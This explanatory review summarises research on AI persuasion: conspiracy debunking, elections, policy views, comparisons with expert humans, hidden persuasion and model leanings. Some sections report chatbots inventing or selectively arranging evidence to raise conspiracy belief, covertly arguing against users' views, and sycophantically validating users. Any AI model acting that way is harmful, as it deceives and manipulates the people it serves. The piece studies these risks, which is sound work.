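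In September 2026 the authors updated their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It now has 748 participants in the first experiment, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second. The total is 2,094, compared with 2,190 in the paper, and 2,044 of these people rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20%, that the fall lasted two months, and that the effect extended to other conspiracy theories and to intentions. Unlike the published account, the correction uses only one of the second experiment's two waves to analyse protest intentions. It also calculates the headline results with ordinary standard errors instead of the robust ones described in the paper, which rely on fewer assumptions about the data.

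The 2024 figures, including those above, may therefore change slightly, but the main finding probably will not. *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026, although the archive's documentation refers to corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials.

The original team did the reanalysis itself, so new experiments by other people are especially useful. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for conspiracy theories about health, found by a separate group in the Netherlands and Germany. The original team has also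 repeated its result several times.

The team also set up a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could try the conversation, and the lead author gave the data to Justin Dollman. His *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) found that 61% of users who finished became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. This is a rougher check than the laboratory work, because there was no control group, the users were mostly well-educated Democrats, and some were probably joking. Still, an average fall in belief can include people who became more certain, as 17% did here.

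### Which part of the conversation matters

A conversation with an AI could change beliefs for reasons that have little to do with evidence. People might defer to a machine that seems neutral, feel flattered by its attention, or give in to long replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by altering one part of the procedure at a time. An earlier version of the paper had 1,297 participants in eight groups, and the latest has 1,290. Average belief fell in every group:

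| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the original procedure | 10.9 |
| The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI had to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
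| The AI had to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts and arguments, made a clear difference. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. In this group, 5.7% of participants moved from the believing side of the scale to the other, compared with 16.5% under the original procedure. The abstract of the earlier version of *Just the facts* described the effect on this group as null, whereas the latest version reports a small but significant fall in belief. A confident AI may therefore have a little influence even when it offers no evidence.

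The experiment was less able to rule out moderate differences, because its comparisons could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. For people who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, the results are compatible with an effect up to about six points smaller or two points larger. The effect clearly remained substantial despite the warning, which is encouraging for the test of disclosure, but the warning may have reduced it.

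A further experiment with 903 people tested whether conversation was necessary. A full dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message that answered the participant's reasons, with no chance to reply, had about 79% of that effect. The study of recent shootings suggests that the answer has to be tailored to the person. Conversation lowered participants' belief in their theory by about six points more than reading a list of 15 checked facts about the event did. However, as with the static list in the writing experiment, people may have read the list less attentively.

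The effect does not seem to depend on deference to a machine either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. Across three experiments in which people knew they were talking to an AI, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

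Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than it had for older theories. It more often advised caution while so little was known, asked what would support the participant's suspicion, or recommended credible sources. Belief still fell by seven points. Pointing out that a conclusion has little support can evidently reduce belief in it, even without evidence for a rival explanation. The model also made factual errors. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

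If evidence is what changes people's minds, those who care most about evidence should change most. *Just the Facts* tested this in the 2024 data, using a questionnaire on willingness to revise one's beliefs. The effect was 3.7 points larger for people who scored one standard deviation higher. But under one of the paper's two statistical methods, the data were almost equally likely whether or not this pattern is real, and participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation. The comparison between the groups in the table is much stronger evidence that people were responding to reasons.

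### Questions instead of facts

If people can reconsider a belief by examining reasons they already have, an AI could help without making any claims of its own. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Street epistemology is a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief.

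A survey asked 2,036 Americans how much they agreed with several statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers then picked a conspiracy theory that the person agreed with, preferably one rated near 8. One group talked to a chatbot that asked why they believed the theory and then what doubts they had. Another group wrote down their doubts, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it. Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

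A fourth group wrote down doubts about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much. Prompts to reflect therefore seem to lower confidence whether or not a belief is sound. This may sometimes be an improvement, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and trying to explain a belief can expose the gaps. But someone who has forgotten their good grounds for a belief could end up less confident than they should be.

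Reflection may not have caused these falls. Every group did some task, so there was no untreated group to show how much ratings would have fallen anyway. The researchers had picked statements that people agreed with, and regression to the mean would lower the second rating. *Just the Facts* offers a partial check, because one of its groups rated their belief before setting out their evidence in detail and another rated it afterwards. The averages were 82.5 and 80.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. This suggests that listing one's evidence again has little effect on belief, but it does not rule out an effect of reflection, because both groups had already written a short account of their theory.

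The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere did not change significantly after either the questioning chatbot or the written tasks. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, people in the top tenth on a similar measure lowered their belief in their own theory by about nine points more than the control group. The two projects used different scales and chose theories in different ways, so the comparison is loose. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who has thought about a plot for years may gain little from reflecting on what they already believe, including what is false, but can still learn from a new fact.

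### Arguing for a false theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an AI gives people inaccurate or unfairly chosen evidence. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

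Standard GPT-4o and a version that a research group had modified to stop refusing requests both raised belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it by about as much, on average, as they lowered it when arguing against it. The last experiment used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 when it argued against. Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points and lowered it by 19, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people who were supposed to hear the case for it.

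Arguments against a theory did produce very large changes more often than arguments for it, which could mean that truth has an advantage when people reconsider a belief completely. But for the average participant, a confident case with plenty of apparent facts was persuasive whether or not the facts were true. This fits evidence that information-dense messages are the most persuasive in conversations about policy. People have no good way to check a dozen claims while chatting, so being misled can feel much like being informed.

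Unlike the committed believers in the 2024 study, these participants had no settled view, which may also have made them easier to move in either direction. The experiments do not show whether an AI could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory to believe it.

#### Accurate but misleading

In one experiment, researchers required GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the conspiracy theories were as effective as before, but arguments in favour became much weaker. In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to support a theory, it did not, and the accurate information it presented often led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

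Even when the AI supported the theory, it had only 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had without the requirement, though that is still a good deal of influence for a false conclusion. The AI could choose suspicious-looking facts, leave out their context, or place two true statements side by side to suggest a link. The earlier conversations were not mainly lies either. When the modified GPT-4o argued for a theory, fact-checking software rated about 27% of its checkable supporting claims as false, compared with 12% when it argued against one.

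This makes accuracy a weaker safeguard than it seems. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from sample conversations in the 2024 study and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is good evidence that the AI did not fabricate its case, but true claims can still leave out evidence for the other side, as in Breakey's example. Including such evidence would probably have changed little for most of the theories in the study, because they are poorly supported. It could matter much more on a question where informed people disagree.

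The 2024 study included a small test of whether the method also weakens true beliefs. About 1.2% of participants, roughly 26 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments on human subjects. Their belief in it did not fall significantly, and the effect differed from that for false theories. But with so few people, the estimate is extremely imprecise.

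#### Corrections and conduct

Everyone assigned to hear the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. Then a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation, rebutted the false claims. On average, these participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

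People therefore gave up the new belief once they learned how they had acquired it and heard the other side. The procedure combined disclosure with counterarguments, so it cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. Debriefing alone had no such effect in the writing experiments, which suggests that the detailed rebuttal was more important. Belief also fell below its starting point, so the correction seems to have worked as a debunking conversation as well as cancelling the false claims.

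In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also went through a correction, and they kept their new belief. This is the clearest difference between the two kinds of change, but the test was uneven. The second AI was instructed to rebut false claims, not to make the best case for the conspiracy, so people whom the first AI had mostly told the truth would have heard few objections. A fairer test would give both groups a well-informed opponent.

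Arguments for and against a theory also differed in their effect on what participants said they would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. Arguments in favour had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by about nine points, which was not quite significant, although both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points.

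People may have partly distrusted the case for the conspiracy, or they may have believed it but feared for their reputation. People whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side showed the same difference in what they would share, which gives some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the posts are better evidence of what people are willing to say in public than of whether they held the new belief.

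The paper gives conflicting accounts of how participants rated the AI. Its abstract says that people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, but a later passage reports higher ratings from people who heard the case against one. It is therefore unclear from these ratings whether people think less of an AI that misleads them.

Before participants left, the researchers corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory, so nobody knows yet whether a false belief acquired this way would also have lasted for two months.

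## Dialogues that change policy views and voting preferences

Changes in policy views are harder to judge than changes in belief about conspiracy theories, because policy views depend on values as well as facts. A chatbot can make an honest case for or against raising the minimum wage, so the direction of someone's shift does not show whether they reasoned well.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of experiments on policy views, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their rating. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they completed seven, which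 took about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. Those who initially disagreed with it moved an average of 15.2 points.

Part of this effect came from having a conversation rather than reading a single message. GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points further in conversation than with a single 200-word message, a gain of 41%. The gain was 52% for GPT-4.5, a larger model.

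### Elections and advertisements

Lin and colleagues tested preferences between election candidates in a *Nature* paper published at the same time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two, knowing that it would try to persuade them.

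*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in ten voters in those two countries started supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

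Participants knew the chatbot's purpose, so a demand effect is possible. The American shift of 3.9 points exceeds Woodley and colleagues' limit of d = 0.20 only if the standard deviation of the ratings was below 19.5 points (3.9 ÷ 0.20). The Canadian and Polish shifts are harder to attribute to a demand effect, because a 10-point shift reaches the limit even with a standard deviation of 50, the largest possible on a 0 to 100 scale.

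Americans were easier to move on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points in Lin and colleagues' experiment on the measure. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by autumn 2024 and had probably thought less about psychedelics. The difference in shifts suggests that chatbots have more effect on opinions that people have not yet worked out. The large shifts in Canada and Poland fit this idea less well, since those experiments also concerned candidates in national elections.

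Waldron puts the pro-Harris effect at about four times that of television advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This was the larger of the two American shifts, and the pro-Trump effect would be only about one and a half times that of the advertisements. The advertisements were also tested in separate experiments, on different people from Lin and colleagues' participants.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talk with one of four chatbots. The campaign video and the chatbots both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The campaign video raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. In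 *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an overlapping team had found no such advantage for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The chatbots also had much more of people's time. In a typical conversation they wrote 614 words, which takes a few minutes to read, and participants were paid to read them, which a campaign cannot count on. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot currently limits its use compared with broadcasting. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher whom Myers and Rosenbluth interviewed, also expects it to be very hard to get people to engage outside an experiment. The measured shifts are therefore best read as the effect of a conversation on people who have already agreed to have it.

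### AI against skilled human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of g = 0.02 (g is d corrected for small samples), which chance could easily produce. But the results varied a lot from study to study, and seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages, not conversations. The average also describes older systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and nearly half of the participants took part in the experiments with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

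Newer AI models are clearly more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

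The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI, which the researchers had told to focus on providing information, moved people by about 13 points and outperformed every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
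|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. After coaching, their average persuasive effect was only one point higher, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

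These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human replies, which also meant the debaters had to type everything from scratch. People may do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them.

### Model size, training, instructions and personal data

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested separately how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on its size, its training, its instructions and what it knows about the user. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Among commercial models, however, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The likely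 cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and made a small one that can run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate successful conversations did not help noticeably.

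The models' instructions mattered about as much. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling models to appeal to the listener's own moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, made them less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

Giving the model personal data, such as the user's age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.4 points. This is the benefit beyond responding to what the user types, which any chatbot can do without such data. The result is therefore consistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which a conversation about someone's own reasons worked better than a list of facts.

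#### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that many of these differences come down to the number of checkable factual claims a model makes. When they compared the eight instructions they had tested, each additional claim went with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The estimated correlation was 0.76, though the plausible range was enormous, from 0.05 to 0.99. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 overall. If every claim adds the same amount, the extra claims should be worth

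0.30 × (22.1 − 5.6) ≈ 5 points

and these combinations were in fact 6.5 points more persuasive than average.

The experiments with debaters tested the idea more directly. The AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters'. With these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

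This is strong evidence that the amount of text matters, since the researchers assigned the limit at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because the limit reduced everything else in the messages too. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. But the restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else persuasive that is not captured by counting claims.

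The main evidence against the explanation comes from Chen, Kalla and Le, who tested the same instruction to provide information with seven models on two issues and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it clearly weakened OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 persuaded 17% of participants with a simple instruction to persuade and 13% with the information instruction, while GPT-5 persuaded 20% and 11%. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change attitudes more than others.

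Chen and colleagues found the largest changes in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, and smaller changes where it argued with them. These patterns are hard to interpret because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees, and to argue with someone who keeps objecting. Comparing the randomly assigned instructions avoids this problem, and shows that telling the chatbot to give more facts can backfire.

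Newer models may already provide about as many facts as people can use. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made about two factual claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments, though the comparison was not controlled. Telling such a model to add more facts may mostly displace other effective ways of persuading. If so, the number of claims would explain why AI outperforms people who type slowly, but not which AI is most persuasive.

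### Good reasons or too many to check

If information drives these shifts, people may be responding to reasons, as they should when forming a considered view. Or they may be receiving more one-sided claims than they can check, and assuming an argument is strong because it is long.

Several results favour the view that people respond to reasons. Facts worked better than stories or moral appeals. Personal data added little, though one would expect it to help more if the chatbots were exploiting individual weaknesses. Myers and Rosenbluth report that in one trial, a chatbot's effect fell by about half when Lin and colleagues stopped it from using facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might also make a model worse in other ways. The experiment with short, slow replies is more convincing. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each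 fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven.

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, so the accuracy of what participants heard depended partly on which side the researchers had assigned.

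Participants hardly noticed when their partners made false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. False claims contributed as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned something. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

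In the 2025 experiments, a model that the researchers had told to make up information was no more persuasive than one with the ordinary information instruction. False claims seem to be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it reliably knows. Listeners still found an invented statistic about as convincing as a real one.

Even if the chatbots had been perfectly accurate, each person would still have heard only one side. In the election experiments, the researchers assigned that side at random. A likely Trump voter whose chatbot argued for Harris moved towards Harris, and a likely Harris voter whose chatbot argued for Trump moved towards Trump. Each may have responded sensibly to what they heard, but with the other chatbot, the same person would have heard a different selection of facts and probably given a different answer. A person whose view depends this much on which chatbot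 they were assigned has not yet reached it by weighing the relevant reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could increase persuasion. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two involve judging the content, while the third is a shortcut that would work equally well for a bad case. The data do not distinguish between the three. True and false claims had similar effects, but this does not prove that people used the shortcut, because someone who judged each claim by how plausible it sounded would also be unable to detect a convincing false claim in 14 minutes.

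People probably do respond to reasons, or to what look like reasons, without being able to weigh them properly, because they have no time to check the claims and hear only one side. Both problems come from the design of the conversation, so an AI that made fewer claims and presented both sides might produce changes of view that people have better reason to keep.

### Petitions and donations

A change of view that affects what people do appears to pass one test of a considered view. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty, with their own name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

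Yet the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Both experiments compared too few versions to rule out a moderate correlation. But the two effects also appeared in different people, with opinions changing mostly among those who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mostly from those who already had.

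Many of the additional signatures therefore show people acting on a view they held before the conversation, which is not evidence that the AI changed what they think. In a similar test in the expert comparison, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. In the preregistered comparison, the difference was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Participants were giving away money they had only just received, so the result is weak evidence about larger or regular donations.

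### Months later

Most of these ratings come from the minutes after a conversation, when the arguments are still fresh. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment remained after a month.

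The study of expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 of about 4,000 participants in the policy experiments rated their issues again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

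About six-sevenths of the shift in policy views had disappeared by the follow-up, but the part that lasted makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Belief in conspiracy theories, by contrast, stayed almost as low after two months as it had been right after the conversation. The follow-up periods differ, but the effect in the policy experiments had already shrunk by more than half after one month.

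One possible reason is that the conspiracy chatbots rebutted the evidence behind a person's belief, and someone who has learned why that evidence fails may have no reason to return to the belief. Few policy views depend on a single piece of evidence. People also return to friends, newspapers and parties that supply the arguments the chatbot left out. If hearing those arguments is why the shifts faded, many participants did eventually weigh both sides, and most of the chatbot's effect did not last. But participants may simply have forgotten what they read, in which case the fading is little evidence of what they would think with all the arguments in front of them.

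The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Long, rapid messages like the AI's leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little thought to be short-lived. Even so, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', although both figures are imprecise.

The remaining 1.9 points may not be spread evenly across people. If about one person in 26 kept a 50-point change while the rest returned to their earlier opinion, the people who kept the change would be the most likely to have changed a considered view.

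## Assistants that are not openly persuading, and long everyday use

Participants in the policy experiments had agreed to discuss an issue with a chatbot meant to argue one side of it. In most everyday use of AI, people ask for help with things like an email or a spreadsheet, and politics comes up in passing, if at all.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change opinions under these conditions. Kalla, who also worked on the tuition-fee experiment, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

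Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a two-choice question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Timing may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Arguments from the first weeks had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. In the 2025 British experiments on policy views, about 40% of the shift remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation had shrunk by the same proportion, it would still have been about 0.14, four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

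The smaller estimate is also imprecise. If the groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be around 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for initial views. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, or one as large as 0.12 standard deviations.

How much each hidden argument influenced people depends on how often the policy came up. If the arguments affected only those who saw them, then

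average effect = share of people who saw the arguments × effect on those people

If the policy came up once a week for everyone, each of the eight occasions would have added only 0.034 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.004 standard deviations, and people would have been almost immune to the arguments. If it came up for just one participant in ten, the effect on those people would have been 0.034 ÷ 0.1 = 0.34 standard deviations, about as large as that of the open conversation. The group average is the same in both cases, but the second implies a much greater danger to someone who regularly discusses politics with a slanted chatbot.

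### Models with no instruction to persuade

Kalla's chatbot argued against people's views because it was set up to. Ordinary models can also lean towards one side of an issue because of how their developers trained them. The concern that this could influence voters dates to at least 2024, when Potter, Lai and colleagues published the conference paper *Hidden Persuaders*, cited in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

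Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the leanings of 43 models by having them vote on bills and court cases and answer survey questions. On the survey questions, every model was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. But a model's overall position could hide large differences between issues. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on policing.

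These leanings were weaker when models answered political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. The researchers put the questions to five newer models and had a panel of three other models judge the answers. The panel classified between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. The rest leaned liberal more often than conservative.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether such leanings influence people by asking 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants usually discussed a proposal with a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported it. The researchers chose conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models for each topic. They told some models to argue for their side and the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

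Instructing the model to argue made people 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on its side. Without that instruction, the estimated effect was −0.2 points. The confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 1.4 points (a rough conversion from the paper's odds ratios), so a large effect is unlikely.

This result does not show that people ignore a slant. To check the instructions, the researchers looked at which side the conversations ended on. Conversations with uninstructed models ended on the model's supposed side 50% of the time, compared with 60% for models told to argue. If this check reflects what the models wrote, leanings that were clear in survey answers mostly disappeared in conversation, leaving participants little slant to respond to. A yes-or-no question after three minutes could also miss small changes of opinion.

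Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used longer conversations and a finer scale, and they did find a shift. They asked 616 people in Britain to place their view on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered again. Depending on the group, the researchers told the model to maintain one of the two positions on feminism or simply to discuss the topic, but never to persuade. People in the control group recorded their own views aloud instead, so a difference from this group is unlikely to come just from putting thoughts into words.

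Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model with no assigned stance moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. That would be nearly 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about as much as likely Trump voters moved after talking to a chatbot that openly supported Harris. People moved 0.96 points towards the same view when the model had to maintain it, but only 0.38 points the other way when it had to maintain the opposite.

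In 73% of the conversations where the model had no stance, it brought up facts or examples that the user had not mentioned. When it had to defend the view that feminism has not gone far enough, it responded to the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed, but when it had to defend the opposite view, it did so for only 24% of those who disagreed and more often changed the subject.

Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training gave GPT-4o a leaning that makes it better at arguing one side. They also acknowledge that good, widely accepted arguments for the other side may be harder to find. Some participants may have changed their answer but kept their original view, because it is awkward to say that feminism has gone too far after talking for ten minutes with a voice that seems to support feminism.

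The two experiments can be reconciled, because GPT-4o seems to have favored the same side in many of the conversations about feminism, while the models that Aldahoul and colleagues left uninstructed may not have consistently favored one. A model can apparently shift opinions without being told to persuade, but only on topics where its leaning shows in what it tells people.

Neither team measured opinions again later. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, but they suggest that returning to the same assistant could keep renewing a small shift. Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this, since eight weeks of repeated use produced almost no change. However, a policy that rarely came up would have had little chance to build up an effect.

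### Assistants that agree with the user

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model tended to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger.

Most experiments so far would miss this kind of influence, because an assistant that makes supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed may leave the average opinion unchanged. Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, so its small effect is weak evidence of what constant agreement would do.

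*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research on personal disputes in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than people judging the same situation did. This flattery was associated with users being more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Users also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and trusted them more.

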